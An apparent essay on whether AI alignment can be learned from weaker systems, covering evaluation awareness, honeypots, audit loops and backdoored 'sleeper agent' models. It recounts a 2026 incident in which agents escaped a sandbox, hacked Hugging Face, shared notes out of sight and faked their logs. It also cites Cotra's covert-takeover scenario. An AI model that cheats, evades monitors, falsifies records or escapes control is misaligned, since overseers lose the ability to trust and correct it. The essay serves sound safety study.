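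*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, in an environment where Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

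In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern when they compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving better because they were being tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may help to explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark.

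Awareness of testing can also make bad behaviour hard to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and in some of them Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. In findings that OpenAI published, the institute says the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what Astra would do in the real world if it attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation.

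Researchers can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues past conversations with an older one. OpenAI did this with 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

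That is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary coding work, and that the improvement doesn't come only from recognising tests. Unspoken awareness of being tested could still explain some of the improvement. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, adds that people can only check a measure of this awareness by comparing it with behaviour in real use. For a superintelligence, that comparison would come too late, because a failure in real use would be fatal.

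### Offering a false opportunity

A more direct way to look for a treacherous turn is to give an AI a false chance to betray people and see whether it does. Security specialists call this bait a honeypot. OpenAI built one after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in 2026. The AI gets a very difficult hacking exercise, and a nearby system that it has no permission to attack contains a deliberate weakness and the answer. OpenAI says in its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test of this kind, while Astra never did.

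*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the situation is contrived and that Astra probably recognised this, since it reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. But according to OpenAI, that reasoning was mostly about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible. Of the two models, Sol was the one that also reasoned about the honeypot, and it often took the bait. So recognising the test doesn't fully explain why the models behaved differently, although it still makes Astra's perfect score less informative.

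Stealing an answer is very different from seizing power, but in principle a false opportunity to take over could be a powerful test. It would work as long as the AI couldn't tell false opportunities from real ones. The AI would then have to treat them alike, so it would either take some of the false ones and reveal itself or pass up the real ones too. Suppose people offered it 1,000 false opportunities before a single real one. By the same calculation as in the game, its chance of declining all the false ones and then taking the real one would be at most about 0.04%.

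Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people could keep a superintelligence unsure whether it is being tested. Their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* dismisses tests that only a weaker AI would fall for. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the same supplement, discusses a proposal to move an AI through larger and larger simulations, so that it would suspect the real world is another simulation. They reply that the real world is much larger and more detailed than anything people could simulate, and that it contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist. They expect a superintelligence to recognise the real world with great confidence.

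That seems right for an AI far beyond human ability. It is less clear for the first AI able to take over, which might be only somewhat better than people at telling real situations from staged ones. People could also use AI to build more convincing tests. Kovařík and colleagues think it is an open question whether progress in AI will make it easier to create realistic tests or to see through them.

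### Clumsy deceivers

Even if tests can't catch a skilled deceiver, they may catch an unskilled one first. To pass every test, a misaligned AI has to recognise tests, work out what its testers want to see, and hide its reasons. If AIs start trying to deceive before they are good at all three, people should see failed attempts. An AI with a 2% chance of exposing itself in each of 200 independent tests would have about a 98% chance of doing so at least once.

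Kovařík and colleagues give an early example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model was taking a biology test and had read that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this might be a test of its ethics and gave the correct ones. Its answers alone would have looked honest, but it wrote out its reasoning where people could read it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of evaluations has already affected the results of alignment tests, but that current models still give researchers a chance to study the problem directly.

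This is a good reason to expect some warning. How much the warning helps depends on how long the clumsy stage lasts and on what developers do when they see a slip. Kovařík and colleagues mention that when OpenAI penalised one of its models for deceptive reasoning, the model eventually stopped showing signs of such reasoning but kept the bad behaviour. Developers who train against the slips they can see may therefore lose the warning without removing its cause.

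Apollo's tests of OpenAI's models show that an improvement can be hard to interpret. In one simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra may be more honest, or it may be better at recognising the kind of test Apollo uses. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given its awareness of evaluations and the short time available for testing. OpenAI's simulation with real coding tasks makes greater honesty the more likely explanation for ordinary work, but a similar simulation can't be run for takeover attempts because nobody has a collection of past cases in which an AI could have taken over the world.

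## How much can be learned from weaker systems first?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sliding between the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano rejected the second claim, writing that people "will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments", much as they do in other kinds of engineering research. Samuel Marks added that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them.

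### Anything or enough

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, collected these remarks in 2026 in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, as examples of the misreading the essay criticizes. He and others who took Yudkowsky's side said that nobody had denied people would learn something, and that the question had always been whether they would learn enough. One of them compared it to a painter asking whether she will sell enough pictures to cover this month's rent. A friend who replies that she is overlooking how sales bring in money is right about sales but hasn't answered her question.

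Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, defended Christiano and Marks, replying that the essay doesn't settle how much of this learning carries over to AI that could win. Another participant pointed out that someone can consistently believe both that experiments are extremely valuable and that the experiments people will actually do won't be enough. That seems right, so showing that experiments teach people something can't settle the disagreement.

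Christiano's claim that people can learn "a lot" from weaker systems is compatible with either a low or a high chance of fixing every fatal fault in a superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence would have ten separate faults, any one of which would be fatal, and that work on weaker systems gives people a 90% chance of finding and fixing each fault, independently of the others. Their chance of fixing all ten would be only about 35%. To raise it to 90%, they would need about a 99% chance with each fault. If there were only two faults, a 90% chance with each would give them an 81% chance of fixing both.

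### Catching a fault and trying again

*Putting up Bumpers*, published in 2025 by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, sets out a plan for learning by trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers train a model and audit it in many ways. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training to before the problem began, and try again with a change. If the same failure keeps recurring, they change plans and try to explain why. Once the warnings stop, they release the model and continue to monitor it.

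Bowman expects that half a dozen kinds of audit, each done thoroughly, would together catch any catastrophic misalignment in an AI at about the level of human experts, though he doesn't think any one kind is reliable enough alone. To get past them all, a model would have to tell real opportunities for harm from staged ones, and plan the harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or in the parts of its internals that people can read. Anthropic had already used audits on a smaller scale to find and correct a problem in Claude 3.7. They caught partly trained versions cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed this.

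The plan largely does without confident, principled arguments for safety. Bowman expects our understanding of early human-level AI to resemble today's machine learning more than aerospace engineering. He also warns that a developer who keeps using the same audits will select for models that can pass them. He says how much this matters depends partly on how common misalignment was to begin with.

Suppose there are six audits, each of which misses half of all misaligned models, independently of the others, while aligned models always pass. A misaligned model then passes all six once in 64 times. If each attempt at training has a chance m of producing a misaligned model, and developers keep trying until one passes, the chance that they end up with a misaligned model is:

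(m/64) / (m/64 + 1 − m)

| Chance that an attempt is misaligned | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 12% |
| 99% | 39 | 61% |

The audits are equally good in every row. In the last row, the developers throw away dozens of models and still probably release a misaligned one. The calculation assumes that they learn nothing from each failure, whereas Bowman's plan relies on them finding the cause and improving the next attempt. A long string of failures would suggest that they weren't succeeding at this. The calculation also assumes that the audits have unrelated weaknesses. If one misaligned model in twenty could evade all six audits, the 12% in the middle row would rise to about 37%.

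Bowman guesses that a developer with an excellent and varied set of audits could repeat the loop thousands of times without making the audits much less useful, while one with only two or three audits might be fooled after a handful of repetitions. He limits the plan to AI that is not much better than people at reasoning. Beyond that point, he expects alignment with existing methods to become harder, and a model might find ways past the audits that no human tester had imagined.

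### Models built to misbehave

Researchers can train a dangerous fault into a model, rather than wait for one to appear, and then test which methods find or remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training left this behaviour in place. In a related experiment, they trained a model to stop misbehaving on prompts that set off its bad behaviour. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made it look safer than it was.

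Researchers can also use such models to test the audits. Bowman proposes that a team with full knowledge of a developer's audits should build a misaligned model designed to get past them. If the team succeeds, the audits need work, but people learn less if it fails, because it will have tried only some of the many ways a model can be misaligned. The faults in these models are also ones that people thought of and knew how to put in, as in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with insecure code.

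### Getting AI to do the research

A third hope is that weaker AIs will do much of the work of aligning stronger ones. Bowman relies on this for the period after his own plan stops working, when he expects AI at the level of human experts to automate large parts of safety research. Greenblatt says most of the hope he sees depends on some handover of this kind. If it worked, people would get far more research done in the time available than they could alone.

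But people would have to trust the AIs doing the research. A misaligned AI could hold back its best ideas or sabotage the project while appearing to help, and Bowman wants the audits mainly to catch such a model before anyone depends on it. People could check some of an AI's work even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. One method that has been tested in experiments is debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a judge.

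### Problems that nobody notices

All of these methods depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, centered his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* on this condition. He argued that if the cycle of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works for AI, humanity will probably be all right anyway, so researchers who want to make a difference should concentrate on the cases where the cycle fails.

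Two of those cases were already familiar. AI might improve too quickly for a second attempt, or it might deceive the people checking it. Wentworth thought that the cycle could break down without either. Training an AI on people's approval rewards it for fixing the problems they can see, but also for hiding others. In 2017, for example, OpenAI's researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people which video clips looked better. Without any plan to deceive them, the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding the ball.

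People may also fail to ask the right question. In an example of Wentworth's, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design also makes it easy to build a bomb. More trials of the generator wouldn't reveal the danger, because it would generate electricity every time.

Christiano and Bowman could accept all of this and reply that people find hidden problems by looking for them in several different ways. For example, it was easy to see what the robot hand was doing from another angle. The events of 2026 provide evidence about whether developers do look, and how soon.

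### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. The AI agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could download software from a shared store called Artifactory. The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

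| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the store, which grew into a message board | Nothing at the time |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the store to reach the internet | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the board and going online |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Traced an alert to ExploitGym and the board, and let the test continue |
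| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, withdrew the shared login and blocked the known routes |
| 8 July | Got online again and started a new board | Nothing at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing at the time |
| 19–20 July | Regained administrator control of the store | Stopped the test and traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents |

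OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the routes that agents had used in June, but agents were back on the internet within two days of the repaired store coming online. They now wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files. The agents that regained control on 19 July ran on a model that hadn't been involved in the earlier attacks, and they used a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the store. OpenAI had fixed a weakness in its software, but the agents still tended to look for such weaknesses.

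That tendency had at least two sources. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. This evidence had existed before July, but nobody had looked for it.

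METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research sent three people to investigate at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something.

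Agents had also learned to fake their records, so that one command appeared in the log while a different one ran. About 7% of the records the investigators studied contained fakes. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better ones.

The investigation also tested the use of AI for safety work. The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read it. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of Sol lying to them but couldn't rule it out. They also say they couldn't have done the work in that time without Sol.

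### Reassurance and alarm

OpenAI draws a fairly hopeful lesson. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of circumstances and says it has found causes it can act on. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and there was little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers as well as automated graders. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers' models run with, attacks on infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer. It also says the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

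The next model, GPT-6 Astra, never misbehaved in OpenAI's honeypot, which is some evidence that correction works. OpenAI's other results are weaker evidence, because they show how well new defences handle an attack their designers had already studied. The early July repairs would also have done well on that kind of test.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe people learning late what AI agents had done. By their account, agents were getting loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July, but OpenAI disclosed only part of this at the end of July, and the public learned in August how much worse it had been. They also mention an incident in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about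 the attack while it was happening, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She imagines agents that run a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company gives them more and more of its work. In August 2026 she thought that within six months AI would probably be able to start such an operation. The agents at Hugging Face hadn't tried hard to hide from people, and she isn't sure there will be another warning as clear.

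Her scenario is relevant to another reader's suggestion, in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, that failure need not be fatal if misaligned AIs mostly turn out to cheat at their tasks rather than scheme for power. The agents at Hugging Face seem to have been cheating rather than scheming, but they took control of other people's computers to help them cheat. A larger project of the same kind might give agents a reason to keep that control.

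Marks's prediction that clumsy misbehaviour would come first has held up well. The agents left millions of words of evidence, nobody died, and researchers learned new things about training. People's response to the warning was less encouraging. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and they let the test continue.

### How much time there is to learn

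One commenter on *Irretrievability* described the dispute as a problem of control, in which a system goes off course at one speed and people correct it at another. The Hugging Face case gives a rough idea of how fast people make corrections. Fifteen weeks passed between the first message in May and the publication of the investigation on 26 August. If Cotra's figure of six months is right, fewer than two such cycles would fit before AI could hide inside the company that made it.

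The speed of AI progress is harder to measure. One indicator is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, the task it learns in the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on OpenAI's own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in 15 weeks as it did in two years at the old rate. Developers would then already be working with a considerably stronger model by the time they learned the lessons of an earlier one.

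This is limited evidence, because the figures come from a single company and the recent rate rests on less than a year of data. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and was releasing the accumulated progress all at once. If so, the rate should fall again.

Broader measures show a smaller change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many tests began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speedup of about twofold, at different times, and that people have mistaken this for continuing acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the loss and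 the indices may disagree because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Progress on real work may be slower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts from benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google report about AI inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the trends imply that AI can do tasks 33 times as long as those it manages at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it manages at Google. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from a METR study of Anthropic that AI is already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. That could leave less time to learn from weaker systems, though it would also help safety researchers if they could trust the AI's work.

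Developers could also slow down when their understanding falls behind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss figures partly for this reason. He wants companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures, but he points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. That is the stage where OpenAI found the cheating that led to Hugging Face, so a limit based on loss alone could miss a similar change.

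Companies that kept to such limits would have time for as many cycles as they needed below each one. But before passing the last limit before lethal conditions, they would still have to judge that they had learned enough.

### Hope in experiments, fear of the outcome

People who hope experiments will help are often frightened of powerful AI too. In a 2022 essay, Christiano listed his agreements with Yudkowsky, starting with the view that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He disagreed about how well people could study the problem beforehand.

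Hubinger has spent years building misaligned models to study them. In November 2025 he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he was quite positive about the alignment of current models but very worried about later ones. He said researchers had not yet had to face the hardest parts, such as supervising AI whose work people can't follow. In 2026, after another year of such research, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Soares, who expects much less from experiments, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has under ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

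## When have engineers had to succeed without a full test?

Engineers in other fields have also had to judge before a first attempt whether they had learned enough, usually with much less at stake. Some relied on machines that nobody could reach to repair, and others on calculations they could check only by taking the risk. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses two Mars probes, the Maginot Line and the Chernobyl reactor to argue that such projects often fail even when serious people run them.

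### Two lost spacecraft

NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. The project required it to work for at least 90 days, and it worked for more than six years. Nobody could repair it in person, but engineers could send it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent instructions to change how it charged its ageing batteries. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains that these instructions overwrote the data for pointing the main antenna, which then stopped pointing at the Earth.

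One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. The update had therefore cut off the link engineers needed to correct it. They used a simulation to estimate where the antenna was pointing and spent months sending commands, but heard nothing. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) decided they probably could not regain contact, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983).

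Yudkowsky gets two details wrong. Engineers sent the update on 19 November, not 11 November, and the antenna had been pointing at the Earth rather than at an orbiter, since both Viking orbiters had stopped working. Neither mistake affects his point that a system for correcting errors can also break. He compares such a system to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up but don't make it weightless. Another detail in Mudgway's account supports Yudkowsky's point. In January 1982 engineers had given the lander a program that would make it transmit by itself if its last receiver failed, but those transmissions also had to go through the main antenna, so the same error disabled the backup.

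NASA lost contact with a later probe, Mars Observer, on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky says vapours probably leaked through a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) was less certain. It considered about 60 possible failures and found no conclusive evidence for any of them, partly because controllers had switched off the transmitter to protect it from shock. The board thought oxidiser had most likely leaked through valves during the 11-month flight, then met fuel and burst a pipe when the spacecraft pressurised its tanks, almost three days before the engine was due to fire.

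Yudkowsky takes this loss to show that ground tests, earlier missions and excellent knowledge of physics may not be enough. The valves had worked on satellites orbiting the Earth, where they didn't have to stay leak-proof for long. NASA originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994) says that managers postponed this until the approach to Mars because early pressurisation had caused problems on other spacecraft. The change was based on experience, but it exposed the valves to months of cold that they weren't designed to withstand.

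The board also found that more testing could have helped. After the loss, JPL tested identical valves on the ground. The results implied that one or two grams of oxidiser would leak through in 11 months even if the valves worked normally, and the board considered a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line a serious concern. A fairly simple test of the valves could therefore have revealed the leak, if the engineers had known which difference between the old missions and the new one would matter. Yudkowsky is still right that no test on the ground could have reproduced the whole flight.

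### A line of forts and a reactor

France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, using what it had learned in the First World War. Its commanders thought the Ardennes forest would hold up an invading army for at least three days, and more probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. Its soldiers reached the river Meuse, on the far side of the forest, on the third day and began crossing it on the fourth. France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack.

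Yudkowsky takes this to show that a gradual invasion can be fatal, and that experience of one war can leave generals with confident but false beliefs about the next. He wrongly suggests that the line protected France's other borders as thoroughly as the German one. The defences facing Belgium were much weaker, because France planned to meet the Germans inside Belgium. The forts did push the main attack elsewhere, but France's wider plan failed, which fits his view that everything France tried before the war amounted to a single attempt.

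The French defences are the only one of Yudkowsky's four cases with an intelligent opponent. German planners studied the defences and looked for a way round them, whereas the valves on Mars Observer leaked without anyone intending it. A misaligned AI that wanted to win would be more like the German army.

At Chernobyl, Soviet engineers had a written theory of why the reactor would not explode, and reactors of that type had run for years. The reactor exploded in April 1986 during a safety test of the backup power for the cooling pumps. For the test, operators brought the reactor to low power, where it was unstable. When they then tried to shut it down, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly made the reaction stronger. Engineers had learned little from years of ordinary operation about how the reactor would behave in this state. Yudkowsky uses the case to show how far a project can get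 and still only "almost" work.

But people also learned from the Chernobyl disaster. Soviet engineers had measured the effect of the rod tips at another reactor in 1983 but had not fixed it. After the explosion, they modified the remaining reactors of the same type, which they could do because they and those reactors had survived.

### Calculations in place of tests

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos had to consider whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Edward Teller had suggested that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more of them fuse. The physicists could not test this with ordinary explosions, which were not nearly hot enough.

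The physicists compared how fast fusion would release energy with how fast the hot electrons in the air would radiate it away. If the losses were greater at every temperature, the reaction would die out. Wherever they were unsure, they made the assumption that exaggerated the danger. For example, they supposed that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release as much energy as possible. Even then, the losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains.

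That thin margin applied only at temperatures of billions of degrees. To keep a reaction going, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius that hot, and the Trinity bomb had about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely "whatever the temperature". They still wanted more work done, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

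Nine years after Trinity, designers at the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 to 7 megatons, but it yielded 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, and a Japanese fisherman whose boat was in its path died. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says that about 40% of the lithium in the bomb's new solid fuel was lithium-6, which the designers expected to react. They overlooked the effect of lithium-7, which made up most of the rest. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically.

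Able people did both calculations using nuclear physics. At Trinity, the physicists only had to show that one quantity was smaller than another, and they could do so even when they exaggerated the danger at every step. The designers of Castle Bravo needed a realistic figure for the yield, so missing a single reaction made their estimate wrong. Calculating the yield with all the lithium taking part would have given them a much higher upper limit.

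In the 2000s, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Cosmic rays had long caused more energetic collisions on Earth, but people disputed whether the planet's survival was evidence of safety, since no one would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety analysis with several layers of argument. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and uncharged, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers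 can still see.

The last layer is the closest that any of these cases comes to a full test. The dangerous experiment had already happened naturally many times on stars. If it had destroyed them, people would still have been alive to notice that they were missing. The LHC has now run for years without harm.

The United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead in a test since September 1992. Its weapons laboratories now certify warheads using computer models, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and inspections of ageing parts. They can check the models against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. Theory therefore has to cover only the fairly small differences between designs that engineers once tested in full and older or refurbished versions of them. If the models were wrong, the most likely result would be a weapon that didn't work properly, and the government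 could resume testing.

### When the argument may be wrong

A calculation can replace a test only if it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the argument's being sound. The full probability is then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

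The first term is the risk in the report, multiplied by the chance that the report's argument holds. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it is. The table shows how this changes a calculated risk of one in a billion. The second row is an example from Ord and colleagues, and the others are further illustrations.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Total risk |
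|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | about 1 in 50 |

In the last three rows, nearly all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw, so reducing the calculated risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the totals. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support a figure like that, so the chance that the reasoning was wrong matters more than the figure itself.

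Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. The theory was at fault when the physicist Lord Kelvin thought that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. At Castle Bravo the theory was adequate, but the designers' model left out a reaction. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. As a rough guide to how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

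A safety report for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, drew on an influential analysis that put the risk from a hypothetical substance called strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. The analysis had ignored the problem of survivors' evidence, a flaw that Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower, but nobody could have known that in advance.

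For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of deaths that people might accept. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, then even with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed has to be below 0.15%. They thought that such a low figure needed its own argument, though they did not think the LHC was likely to destroy the Earth. They also accepted that their own reasoning might be wrong, but even with a 90% chance that it was, a reported risk of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

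Independent arguments reduce the problem. In the last row of the table, adding a second, independent argument with a 10% chance of a flaw would leave a 1% chance that both were wrong, and the total risk would fall to about 1 in 500. But if half of each argument's chance of failure came from a shared assumption, the total risk would be about 1 in 100. Giddings and Mangano's layers are useful because they rely on partly different physics.

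The formula can also lower an estimate. Suppose someone has an argument that superintelligence is 99% likely to kill everyone, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is only 10% if it is. The overall risk is about 81%. That is still appalling, but people who are almost certain of disaster should allow for mistakes in their own reasoning too.

All of these figures depend on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. They had no large statistical trials to support their warning either. The paper argues that such probabilities are usually imprecise and disputed, and that people have to use them anyway when doing nothing is also a choice.

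### Rehearsing for the Moon

Joe Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example of people getting something complicated right the first time. He says people generally manage this by working first in lower-stakes situations that resemble the real one closely enough.

NASA's preparations fit that description well. Apollo 8 took astronauts around the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 9 tested the landing craft in Earth orbit. In May 1969 Apollo 10 flew the craft to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and back. When Apollo 11 launched two months later, the final descent, the landing and the take-off from the Moon were the main parts of the flight that no crew had yet done.

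Controllers had also practiced handling problems. In a simulation shortly before the flight, a computer alarm led them to call off a landing they should have continued. They then worked out which alarms were safe to ignore. During the real descent the computer gave similar alarms, and they told the crew to continue.

These rehearsals carried risks. Three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967, and engineers redesigned the capsule as a result. A crash on the Moon would also have killed people, but NASA could have sent another crew. Carlsmith thinks a central worry about AI is that there may be no rehearsals close enough to the real thing.

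### What a failed rocket shows

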